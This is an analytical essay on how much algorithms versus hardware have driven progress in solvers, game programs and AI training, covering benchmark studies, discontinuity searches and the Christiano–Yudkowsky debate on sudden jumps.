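The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, while the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. When a problem counted as solved if any solver in the group could finish it, both groups solved 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

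The table also shows why it is hard to give algorithms a fixed share of the credit. Upgrading both software and hardware raises the average from 53 problems to 191, a gain of 138. The software upgrade adds 41 problems (30% of the gain) if it comes first and 111 (80%) if it comes second, and neither order is more correct. The share varies because faster hardware helps good solvers more than poor ones, so subtracting a standard hardware effect from a performance record can give a badly wrong estimate of the algorithms' contribution.

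Solvers from the same period differ in how much they gain from a newer computer. Siege, an old solver, solved 37 problems on the old computer and 93 on the new one, but Grasp, another old solver, improved only from 73 to 76. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, did worse on the old computer than the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern machines.

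The choice of problems and solvers also affected the comparison. Fichte and colleagues rejected a benchmark from the early 1990s because a new solver finished almost every problem in under a second. They rejected recent competition problems because many were too large for the old computer. They also left out several old solvers that finished fewer than 20 problems even on the new machine, which favored the old software.

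One of their extra tests comes closer to isolating the effect of an algorithm. It uses SAT solvers that Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style, without special hardware tricks. The older approach backs up when its choices lead to a contradiction, then tries other values. The newer one also works out which choices caused the contradiction and records a rule against repeating them. On the 2019 computer, the older approach solved 4 problems and the newer one 98. When Knuth's preprocessing program simplified the formulas first, they solved 45 and 104. Learning rules therefore added 94 problems without preprocessing and 59 with it.

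Grace studied SAT competitions from 2007 to 2011, in which many test problems reappeared. On 189 industrial and handcrafted problems, the best solving time fell by about 19% a year. Times improved by 24% a year on problems that had taken over 100 seconds, and by 9% on those that had taken less than a second. Her summary gives 5–15% a year for SAT as a whole, lower than most of the averages in her tables.

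Grace also lists problems that the researcher João Marques-Silva picked to illustrate progress. The time to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold speedup on unspecified hardware. Because these examples were chosen in hindsight, she trusts competition results more.

### Chess and Go

Chess programs have Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from game results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to win about 64% of the points. Grace found that the best programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and attributed roughly half of that gain to hardware.

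That split depends on how much a faster processor helps, which is uncertain. Chess programmers often assumed that each doubling of speed added 60 points. When a Swedish rating list moved to computers with processors twice as fast in 2008, the average program gained 120 points, but the new computers also had four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Grace subtracted the likely effects of those two changes and attributed the remaining 0–30 points to the faster processors. The list had also added a much stronger program, Rybka 3, at about the same time, so its ratings alone could not show which change had raised the top score.

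Another list avoids this problem by testing programs on equal hardware. The best program of 2013 was 256 points stronger than the best of 2006, a gain of about 37 points a year from software alone.

Thompson, Ge and Manso reached a very different conclusion in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), for which they collected ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms.

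But later programs had both more computing power and better algorithms, which makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose programs steadily gained 20 rating points a year from better algorithms and 15 from more computing power. Computing power would then statistically explain all the variation in ratings, though it caused less than half the gain. In Thompson and colleagues' data, computing power grew by 38% a year and ratings by 37.6 points. If each doubling of computing power is worth 73 points, as their estimate implies, computing power accounts for about 90% of the gain. If a doubling is worth 60 points, the share is 74%, and if it is worth 30, the share is 37%.

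Thompson and colleagues mention a test showing that a modern chess program running on a single 486 computer from 1994 would have played at the level of world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level a few years later, with 480 specialised processors that examined 200 million positions a second. The test shows how much software matters, but it does not show that hardware was unimportant, because old programs also play much better on modern machines.

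Grace found that Go programs gained about one stone, the game's unit of handicap, per year over three decades. Hardware could again account for around half of that gain, though each doubling of computing power helped less than the one before. Her data end in 2013, before AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, so they don't cover the neural-network programs that followed.

### Physics simulations and factoring

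Grace's figures for physics come from a report that argued for more funding of large simulations. In simulations of nuclear fusion, software had contributed about as much to progress as hardware. For models of magnetic materials, the report attributed a 1,000-fold gain from 1970 to 1995 to faster computers and a 10 million-fold gain to better algorithms. Grace warns that its authors probably chose examples that showed progress.

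Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply to a given number. The largest number factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to more than 220 by 2010, or 5.5 digits a year. But the processor time needed to set a record had also grown about 10,000-fold since 1990, so Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from algorithms.

### Doubling times on one scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, put estimates from several fields on one chart. For each field, it shows how long algorithms took to double effective computing power, meaning that a user with the same computer could do what had previously required one twice as fast. The formula is

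doubling time = years × log 2 ÷ log (gain from algorithms).

For mixed-integer programming, a 50-fold gain over 20 years gives a doubling time of 20 × 0.693 ÷ 3.912, or about 3.5 years. The next table applies this formula to the results above. For SAT, it assumes that the 2019 computer was 20 to 40 times faster than the 1999 one. Since the two teams tied, this implies that software improved by the same factor.

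| Field and period | Gain from algorithms | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, one model, 1988–2003 (Gurobi) | 43,500-fold | 1.0 years |
| Linear programming, average, 1987–2001 (Bixby) | about 1,000-fold | 1.4 years |
| Linear programming, average, 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 9-fold | 6.3 years |
| Mixed-integer programming, 21 years (Hernandez and Brown) | about 680,000-fold | 1.1 years |
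| Mixed-integer programming, 1991 and 2007 versions compared directly (Lodi) | 68-fold | 2.6 years |
| Mixed-integer programming, 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 50-fold | 3.5 years |
| SAT competitions, 2007–2011 (Grace) | 19% less time a year | 3.3 years |
| SAT, about 1999–2019 (Fichte and colleagues) | 20- to 40-fold, assumed | 3–5 years |
| Simulations of magnetic materials, 1970–1995 (Grace) | 10 million-fold | 1.1 years |

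Ho and colleagues say their chart shows that algorithms often double effective computing power every one to two years, though some fields stagnate. They estimate a doubling time of about eight months for language models. In the table, however, every doubling time below two years comes from a hand-picked example, a very long series of solver versions or the boom in linear programming before 2001. The other comparisons give roughly three to six years. The median textbook family has a doubling time of about five years on problems with a million items.

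So a forecaster who expects a doubling every one or two years in a well-studied field is probably too optimistic, at least about problems that people can already solve. The slower figures understate progress on problems at the edge of what is possible, because Koch and colleagues left newly solvable problems out of their averages.

The uncertainty for a single field can be larger than the differences between fields. In chess, if software supplied half of Grace's 50 Elo points a year, and doubling the computing power is worth 60 points, then software gains equaled a doubling of computing power every 2.4 years. If software supplied only 12% of the 37.6 points a year that Thompson and colleagues found, and a doubling is worth 73 points, they equaled a doubling every 16 years. The points on Ho and colleagues' chart also come from different methods, and some are ranges, so small differences between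 fields mean little.

### Algorithms' share of the progress

Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been 50–100% as large as those from hardware. If hardware doubles performance every two years, algorithms alone would double it every two to four years. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the estimate "with low confidence" and adds that nobody had updated the figures since 2013.

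Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained 49–94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. This partly overlaps with the result that algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as hardware, which implies that hardware supplied 50–67% of the total improvement and algorithms supplied the rest. The higher end of Thompson and colleagues' range would mean a smaller share for algorithms.

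The studies also define the non-algorithmic part of progress differently. Grace asked how much progress came from better hardware, while Thompson and colleagues counted all the computing power that programs used, including what people gained by buying more machines. In their five fields, computing power grew faster than hardware improved because users spent more on it. This extra spending can explain some of the difference between the two estimates.

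Thompson and colleagues also found that steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power. A tenfold increase made three-day temperature forecasts about a third of a degree more accurate, and the next third of a degree would take another tenfold increase. In such a field, an algorithm that needs a tenth of the computing power is very valuable to users who would otherwise have to buy ten times as many machines, but it improves their forecasts by only a third of a degree.

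### Why these cases give no share of all families

Every field that Grace studied had improved, while just under half of the textbook families improved little or not at all. Her fields were not a random sample. She warns that people notice problems that are progressing fast, and that the existence of a benchmark may be a sign of progress. Developers also concentrate on what a benchmark measures. She advises treating many of the estimates as optimistic rather than typical.

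Solver data cannot correct for this, because a stagnant field rarely has a company releasing new versions or a competition that preserves old results. Commercial value also matters, since airlines and manufacturers pay for better mixed-integer solvers, but few people would pay for a faster way to solve most textbook problems.

A mixed-integer solver combines several algorithm families, with methods for linear programming, simplifying the problem, finding good solutions early and choosing where to branch. Koch and colleagues could not divide the 50-fold gain among these parts, partly because companies keep their methods secret and partly because the parts make one another more effective. Counting the solver as one family would hide the parts that never improved, but counting each part separately would require data that nobody outside the companies has.

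To estimate what share of all algorithm families improve dramatically, researchers would need to start from a list of problems chosen without knowing which had improved, as the textbook survey tried to do. They would then have to recover or rewrite the old programs for each problem and run them on realistic inputs. Fichte and colleagues found this difficult even for SAT, which has had regular competitions since 2002. The source code for siege, the old solver that gained most from new hardware, seems to be lost.

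## Searches of the record for sudden jumps

The yearly averages that Sherry and Thompson use don't show whether a large gain was steady or sudden. An algorithm that improves 26% a year for 30 years ends up with about the same total gain as one that stands still for 29 years and then improves 1,000-fold, but a forecaster could have predicted only the first from its trend. Telling the two apart requires comparing each advance with the progress before it.

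### Years of progress at once

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially revised in 2020, makes this comparison for many technologies, from ships to explosives. Katja Grace, one of its main authors, also wrote the study of six domains discussed above. The investigation measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived:

jump = (new value − previous value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the previous value.

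AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example of how to express the size of a jump in years. A measure that had been rising by 2 units a year was 600 five years ago and is now 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses logarithms.

The size of a jump therefore depends on how fast the field was already improving. Suppose a 1,000-fold advance comes one year after the previous record. If the field had been improving by 15% a year, the median for textbook families at a million items, the advance is a jump of about 48 years. If the field had been doubling its performance every year, the jump is only 9 years, below the ten-year minimum that AI Impacts uses.

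Two of the rules make the measure hard to apply to textbook algorithms. A burst of progress after a long stall does not count if it only brings the field back to its old trend. A new point also needs at least two earlier ones, so that there is a past rate to compare it with. The textbook families average only 2.4 record-setting algorithms each, so many have no point that could qualify. For example, the second record-setting algorithm for optimal binary search trees was the first to avoid exponential time. The improvement was enormous, but it can't be expressed as years of progress at the past rate because only one algorithm came before it.

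### What the search found

AI Impacts collected about 90 suggestions of abrupt progress from readers, friends, online forums and image searches for steep graphs. Discover reported that the project offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. The researchers then looked for measures with usable data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. They called a jump robust if they judged that it clearly broke with an established trend.

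| Type of jump | Trends with at least one | Share of the 38 trends | Number of jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 20 | 53% | 88 |
| 10 years or more, robust | 16 | 42% | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 15 | 39% | 39 |
| 100 years or more, robust | 12 | 32% | 14 |

Ten events caused the 14 jumps in the last row. One was the first nuclear weapon, which was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. This figure is unrelated to the 14% of algorithm families that saw transformative improvement.

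Only two of the areas concerned algorithms, and both measures also reflect faster hardware. Ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 never jumped ten years ahead of their trend. The largest visible jump was about four years, in 2008, when the Swedish rating list changed computers. The second area was image recognition, where AlexNet won a contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to neural networks. Its error rate was not ten years ahead of the trend either, but that trend covered only the contest's two previous years.

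Two cases provide very little evidence about algorithms in general. Even if 32% of all algorithmic trends contained a large robust jump, two trends picked at random would both lack one 46% of the time.

### A loose upper bound

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats the 32% as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. The true share could be far lower. However, the researchers followed certain trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which would make the figure too low.

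The 32% also covers each trend's whole history, which in some cases is thousands of years long. The average trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large robust jump, or about 3% over 30 years. A 30-year forecast that started from 32% would be about ten times too high, even before correcting for the choice of trends.

A jump can also shrink when the researcher fits a different curve. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. An accelerating curve fits the sizes of earlier warships better, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead. The choice of measure matters too. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar.

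Large jumps may be more common in product features than in product performance. Of 16 trends in features, such as the size of ships, 11 had a jump of at least 100 years. None of the six trends in performance had a jump that large. These trends measured something close to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. People may work harder and more steadily to improve what they actually want, which leaves less room for surprises. But six trends are few, and the features include near-duplicates, such as several records for the height of structures.

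### Steps on paper, slopes in use

The textbook survey and the benchmark studies seem to show different patterns of progress. In the chart on Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings*, each family of algorithms improves in a sudden step whenever somebody finds one with better time complexity. Progress looks more gradual in Grace's chess, Go and factoring records.

The results differ partly because the methods measure different kinds of change. A worst-case bound changes only when somebody publishes an algorithm and a proof, so it can only improve in discrete steps. A benchmark score also rises when a programmer tunes the code, adopts part of an idea or buys a faster machine.

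Averaging across problems smooths the record further. Suppose a new technique makes 5% of the problems in a benchmark ten times faster and has no effect on the rest. The geometric mean, the usual average for speed-ups, rises by 12%. Fewer than two such techniques a year would produce the 22% yearly gain that Koch and colleagues measured for mixed-integer solvers, even though each would be a tenfold jump for people with the affected problems.

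A better exponent can also take decades to benefit users. Suppose an established method takes n² steps on n items and a new one takes 1,000 × n^1.5. The two take the same number of steps at a million items, where √n = 1,000, and the new method is slower below that size. The table shows what happens if the typical input starts at 100,000 items and grows tenfold each decade.

| Years after publication | Typical n | Old method | New method | Gain from switching |
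|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 10¹⁰ steps | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ steps | None; three times slower |
| 10 | 1 million | 10¹² | 10¹² | None |
| 20 | 10 million | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 3.2-fold |
| 30 | 100 million | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 10-fold |

A survey that ignores constant factors would record a 1,000-fold gain at a million items in the year of publication, but the typical user gains nothing for ten years and then about 12% a year. Users with unusually large inputs switch first, so adoption is also gradual. If engineers halve the new method's constant factor, it overtakes the old method at 250,000 items, a size the typical input reaches after four years instead of ten.

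This cannot be the main explanation, though. Sherry and Thompson found that constants had hardly changed in the algorithm families they could check, so long waits for a crossover are probably uncommon outside cases like fast matrix multiplication. A more important reason is that many of the largest improvements came before anyone relied on the slow method, as was probably the case with optimal binary search trees. In linear programming, people did rely on the old method, simplex, but it was already fast in practice.

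In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, Hanson suggests another reason for smooth progress. There may always be plenty of good ideas for algorithms, most of which need too much computing power to explore on current machines, so better hardware steadily brings more of them within reach. This explanation fits solvers and game programs, whose developers learn by running experiments. It fits the textbook families badly, since their progress slowed after the 1970s even as processors sped up, and proving a worst-case bound rarely requires a fast computer.

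Algorithms for problems that people care about do sometimes improve suddenly. The mixed-integer solver release that introduced cutting planes brought an almost tenfold gain. At the 22% a year measured for later solvers, that gain would have taken more than 11 years, enough to pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold if the two versions were a year apart. Some of the ideas were already old, so a reader of the theoretical literature had a better chance of predicting the jump than someone extrapolating running times.

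### Christiano and Yudkowsky on large jumps

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, argued over this question at length in late 2021. Christiano expects progress to be mostly gradual wherever many people are already working on something valuable. He argued that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and attracts investment as it improves, so an observer can track the progress of both before the new one overtakes the old.

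A commenter objected that inventing an algorithm often cuts the exponent suddenly, as merge sort did. Christiano answered that researchers usually find a decent algorithm early and then progress slowly. He guessed that, on problems people care about, big jumps account for about 10% of progress on a logarithmic scale, though he said he didn't know the area deeply. For a million-fold improvement, that would mean a factor of 4 from jumps and a factor of 250,000 from smaller steps. The commenter largely conceded the point about performance, since turning an idea into a working program takes time and money, but still asked whether the ideas themselves come suddenly.

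Christiano's guess is fairly close to AI Impacts' result that large robust jumps accounted for 16% of logarithmic progress. The agreement is only suggestive, because AI Impacts looked for trends that had jumps, and Christiano did not say exactly how big a jump has to be.

Yudkowsky thinks the decisive advance may come from an area that investors neglect because it is not yet profitable. He compared this to an investor in fast animals who would have bred better cheetahs and ignored early humans. Intelligence made humans the fastest animals only once they had enough of it to build vehicles, and by then cheetahs no longer mattered. Christiano replied that the comparison leaves out an important stage, when AI systems too weak to transform the world could still be very useful for research. That usefulness would attract money and competitors years earlier.

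Other commenters pressed Christiano on what counts as a crowded field. Flight in general was fairly crowded before the Wright brothers, but powered aeroplanes were not, so after almost any surprise one can say that the relevant field was small. One commenter distinguished qualitatively new ideas, which are hard to predict, from incremental improvements, and argued that the first version of a new idea may barely beat the old record, with the surprise showing up later as faster progress. Superconductors fit this fairly well. AI Impacts estimates that the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year after a 140-year jump in 1987, up from 0.41 before it. Textbook algorithms often show the opposite pattern, because one leap can use up most of the room for improvement.

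Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned Atari games from very little play. Yudkowsky first suggested that it might refute Christiano's view. By an outside estimate, it cut the amount of play needed about 4-fold. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of 4-fold and 2-fold. On those rough numbers, EfficientZero was about four months ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky agreed that a gain of this size did not challenge Christiano's view.

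Yudkowsky won his one formal bet with Christiano. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from Google and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. For someone who had trusted both forecasters equally, the result would shift the odds to 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano thought a much smaller update was reasonable because neither of them had studied the question carefully.

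The bet was a poor test of whether progress is sudden. Christiano had written beforehand that it had little bearing on crowded fields, since few people had worked on theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any a system had solved. Because a medal requires a threshold score, it can come suddenly even when progress is steady.

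### Data that would decide between them

A better test would start with problems chosen by how widely their algorithms were used, without looking at how those algorithms had improved. Researchers would run every historical program for each problem on inputs of the size users had at the time, and measure each advance in years of past progress. They would also need a record of effort from before each advance, such as spending or the number of developers. Christiano's view implies that jumps should account for a smaller share of progress as effort rises, so finding the same share in crowded fields would be strong evidence against it.

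The researchers should also track methods that had not yet taken the lead. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, increased the speed of crossing by as much as about 350 years of progress at the earlier rate. But aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years and lacked only the range. Someone could have seen the jump coming by tracking aeroplanes, but not by tracking ocean liners alone. The same check on algorithms would show how often the eventual winner was already visibly improving before it took the lead. This matters for AI training too if a few changes supplied most of the gains.

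Estimating the rate of large robust jumps would require a large sample. At 0.1% per problem per year, 100 problems followed for 30 years would yield about three such jumps. At twice that rate, they would yield about six, so a count of four or five would fit either rate.

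## Measured gains in training AI models

It is harder to tell whether a few changes produced most of the gains in AI training than it is for a textbook problem such as sorting. A sorting algorithm either puts a list in order or fails, while a trained neural network never performs its task perfectly. Nobody has proved how little computation a given level of performance requires, so there is no lower bound to show how much improvement is still possible. Performance also depends on the examples the network learns from. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* notes that researchers have no clear measure of how difficult a learning task is, so there is no obvious problem size, n, to put into a formula for the number of steps.

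### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers fix a level of performance and compare how much training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations) two methods need to reach it. The compute-equivalent gain is the old method's compute divided by the new method's. For example, if an old method needs 1,000 units of compute to recognise 80% of the images in a test and a new one needs 250, the gain is 4-fold. To recognise 60% of the images, the old method might need 100 units and the new one 50, a gain of only 2-fold. Because the gain can vary with the level of performance, a reported gain means little unless that level is also given.

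### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown retrained well-known image-recognition networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner. Their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its top five predictions for 79.1% of images. EfficientNet, from 2019, reached that level with 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. The gain came in five steps of 1.2-fold to 4.3-fold and averaged about 70% a year.

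Small decisions affected the measured gain. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the data but had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62, and stopping there would have reduced the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. For the newer networks, Hernandez and Brown reduced the size of each adjustment smoothly during training instead of in steps. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, as much as a typical new architecture did. The measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out any computation AlexNet saved over earlier methods.

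In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to the developer-reported accuracy, compute and data of more than a hundred networks. They estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, a gain of 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.4-fold to 8-fold). They also calculated that Hernandez and Brown's rate could vary about tenfold depending on the target accuracy. An old network can reach an easy target with a little more compute, but it might never reach a hard one. However, Hernandez and Brown tried one harder target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, and found almost the same rate.

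### The 22,000-fold estimate for language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and its *loss* measures how badly it does so. Ho and colleagues collected the losses of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard texts. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens it trained on, D. They then let both become more effective every year:

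loss = A ÷ (N × e^(at))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(bt))^β,

where t is the time in years. The exponents α and β determine how fast the loss falls as N and D grow, while a and b are the yearly improvements in how well methods use parameters and data. In this equation, better methods have the same effect as a larger model and more text.

In the best fit, the required compute halved every 8.4 months, a trend that Ho and colleagues extrapolated to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. The 95% interval for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to gains of about 190-fold to 17 million-fold over those nine years. The data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold, because observing one would have required training an early type of model with far more compute than anyone was using at the time.

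The equation also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues tried versions whose exponents changed over time, and these were about as good at predicting the losses of models left out of the fit. They therefore could not tell from their data whether methods had improved at every scale or mainly at large ones.

### Testing changes one at a time

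If models really became 22,000 times more efficient, it should be possible to find the changes responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find them by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised). They started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the architecture behind nearly all current language models. When it processes a word, it can draw directly on all the earlier words in the passage. Gundlach and colleagues replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

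| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer's main calculation | Normalization after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17-fold |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09-fold |
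| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05-fold |
| AdamW optimizer | Adam optimizer | Negligible |

Normalization keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range. Position encodings give the model information about word order. The optimizer is the rule for adjusting the parameters during training, and the learning-rate schedule controls how large the adjustments are at each stage.

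None of these changes doubled efficiency on its own, and their combined effect was smaller than the separate results suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with four older components: the activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times more efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. They compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T and so exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives a combined gain of 2.7-fold.

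Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time and carries a limited memory forward. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from the separate tests. Adding published estimates for changes they could not test, including better data, brought the total for their small models to only 76-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 290 times as large.

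### Gains that grow with compute

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. They trained Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million. For each architecture, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss achieved with compute C:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α).

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so extra compute helps the Transformer more. To match the Transformer's loss, an LSTM needs compute that grows like the Transformer's raised to the power 1.4. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, as in the textbook families where a lower running-time exponent saves more steps on larger inputs.

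The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4, and it slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's, so the combined benefit of the four newer components was about the same at every scale tested.

The other change that depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues use formulas for both rules and take 1.3 × 10²² operations as the compute budget for 2023. With that budget, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about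 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. Following the Chinchilla rule, developers could match the loss of the Kaplan model with 3.7 times less compute.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated all the gains to the 2023 budget. Because the gains multiply, their logarithms add up, so each change can be given a share of the total.

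| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7-fold | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 3.53 | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed progress. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, account for most of the remaining 2.6-fold gain, based on a published estimate of 2-fold. All the smaller components together account for about 1.3-fold.

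The same methods bring much smaller gains at small scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain from algorithms at 10¹⁶ operations is about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law would give.

### Progress of 63% a year or zero

If a gain grows with compute, its yearly growth rate depends on the method used as a baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with 4.1 times more compute than the year before, the recent trend for notable models. Its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2-fold. The gain over the LSTM grows without any new invention, because the Transformer's advantage is larger at larger scales.

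The baseline problem also affects estimates that credit algorithms with any gains that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this by comparing two formulas. The usual one is capability = A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. A deliberately extreme alternative is capability = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Under the alternative, with T = 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. If the alternative were true, someone who applied the usual formula while T was growing could infer rapid algorithmic progress and wrongly expect it to continue if T stopped growing.

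### Weak points in the reconstruction

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* overstates the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues by treating it as conclusive. Their final experiments took only three days on eight graphics processors. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. The 2023 budget is more than 100,000 times larger.

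Over such a distance, small errors in the exponents greatly change the total. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total would be 485-fold, and if it were 25% larger, the total would be 35,860-fold, even with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ operations. In the first version of the paper, the total was 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain is more robust than the total, because it holds throughout this range of totals.

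The LSTM may also have had room to improve. Gundlach and colleagues began with a well-known 2017 recipe that includes dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Removing dropout lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. With better settings for larger LSTMs, their exponent might be closer to the Transformer's.

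Other estimates of the Transformer's gain vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a 77-fold gain at 2017 levels of compute and cite a 60-fold gain from Ho and colleagues as support. But Ho and colleagues were quoting Hernandez and Brown, who found a 61-fold gain on one translation benchmark. Ho and colleagues' own estimate was 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. They assumed that the Transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, so their equation could not capture an advantage in the exponent.

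The reconstruction also explains less of the earlier estimate than it seems to. Gundlach and colleagues compare their total of 3,360-fold with Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold, a 6.5-fold gap. But the first figure covers 2012 to 2023, while the second covers only 2014 to 2023. A halving time of 8.4 months over the full eleven years would give about 54,000-fold, 16 times the reconstructed total.

### Better data or better algorithms

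Better training data could fill part of that gap. Ho and colleagues' method cannot separate improvements in data from improvements in how algorithms use it, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test different datasets. Beren (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data explains most of what forecasters have recently called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI says the evidence for this includes the shift from barely filtered web pages to processed and synthetic text aimed at particular skills, and the very large sums AI companies spend on data.

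Some of these savings depend on what counts as training compute. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation saves compute for someone who already has that model but doesn't reduce the compute needed to reach a new level of performance for the first time.

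Beren suggested training old and new types of model on both old and new data. Patel and Han (2026) did something very similar in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public dataset. They trained combinations of these with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, changing from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one produced a 12.0-fold gain, while changing the recipe produced a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the progress.

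These gains overlap. Upgrading both the recipe and the data gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas the separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold. The combined saving in compute therefore seems to be only about a third of the product. Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent because adding them explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but that does not mean the savings in compute multiply.

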